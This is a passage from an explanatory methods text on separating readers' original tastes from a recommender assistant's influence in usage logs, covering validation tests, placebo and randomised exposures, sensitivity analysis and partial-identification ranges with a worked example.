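Shoppers' repeat purchases before the hurricanes would not have exposed the mistake. Levine and Seiler simulated one population with strong tastes and no habits, and another with weaker tastes and a habit effect of 0.67. Both populations repeated their purchases at the same rate, and their behavior differed only after a shortage. The running model likewise predicts the same choices in worlds A and B, although their baselines are opposite.

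Testing a model on choices it didn't see during training doesn't solve this if those choices came from the same rule as the training data. The test can still catch some errors. In the simulated recommender study, a wrong choice model predicted choices less well, and the researchers suggest using this to improve choice models. But the test can't detect a wrong split between taste and influence if the error leaves the predictions unchanged.

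Predicting choices after a policy change is a better test, because different values of influence then give different predictions. A model that passes this test may still have the wrong baseline, for example if nobody recorded the first exposure.

### Testing on people and exposures with known answers

The most direct test uses people with measured baselines. A company could ask 1,000 new users about their tastes before the first suggestion, then a year later have an analyst who hasn't seen the answers estimate those original tastes from the log.

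The average error can mislead in this test. Suppose 90 of every 100 readers kept their original taste and the other ten moved by 1.0. An analyst who ignores the log's history and uses everyone's present taste as their baseline has an average error of only 0.1. A method that is off by 0.2 for everyone has twice the average error but is far more accurate for the ten readers the assistant influenced. The company should report results separately for people who changed a lot. It should also ask each question twice beforehand, using one answer to sort people by how much they changed and the other to check the estimates. Otherwise, some readers will seem to have changed a lot only because of an error in the answer the analyst is trying to match.

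The answers also contain errors, so if their standard error is 0.3, even perfect estimates will typically differ from them by about 0.3. Asking people about their views can also weaken an assistant's influence on them, so a method that works for these users may not work for people who weren't asked.

Another test is to run the method on exposures that can't have had any effect. If the assistant recommended an article that failed to load, and the reader never saw even its headline, the article's true influence is zero. A method that estimates an influence of 0.3 has probably mistaken the reader's existing taste, which led the assistant to choose the article, for an effect of the article. Jester serves the same purpose for Sinha and colleagues' method. Simonov and colleagues likewise simulated shoppers without habits, and almost all of their estimates were close to zero.

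A method that always reports zero influence would pass this test perfectly, so methods should also be tested on exposures with a known effect, such as suggestions that the company randomised. A method's estimate from the ordinary log should roughly match the influence the company measured in the experiment.

### Reporting a range

Available tests can't settle every assumption. The analyst can vary the remaining ones and see how much the estimate changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. In the running model's log, as before, the baseline is $x_0 = (0.6 - b)/(0.95 - 0.5\,b)$, so it depends on the influence $b$ that the analyst assumes.

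| What the analyst is willing to assume | Baseline |
|---|---|
| The assistant has no influence | 0.63 |
| Influence isn't negative, and persistence is at least 0.8 | 0.38 to 0.63 |
| Influence isn't negative, and tastes lie between −1 and 1 | −1 to 0.63 |

This is partial identification, in which the data and assumptions together narrow the baseline to a range. The formula also shows how strong the influence would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The conclusion that the reader originally leaned towards economics holds unless influence is 0.6 or more, so someone who doubts it can look for evidence of how strong the influence was.

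The assumption that influence isn't negative also matters. If readers tire of what they see, $b$ could be −0.1, which would put the baseline at 0.70, outside all three results in the table. Simonov and colleagues ran into a similar problem. They propose using their two faulty assumptions to get quick lower and upper bounds on habit. These bounds contained the true value in their main simulations, but failed when the simulated shoppers tended to avoid the brand they had last bought.

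Measurement error widens the range further. If the first reading has a standard error of 0.1, the range of 0.38 to 0.63 becomes roughly 0.13 to 0.84 with a 95% margin at each end. More accurate readings would shrink those margins, but narrowing the range beyond 0.38 to 0.63 would require more evidence about influence or persistence.

Reporting the middle of the range as a single estimate can mislead. The widest range in the table has a midpoint of −0.18, which indicates a mild preference for sport, but the log supports that no better than a preference for economics.
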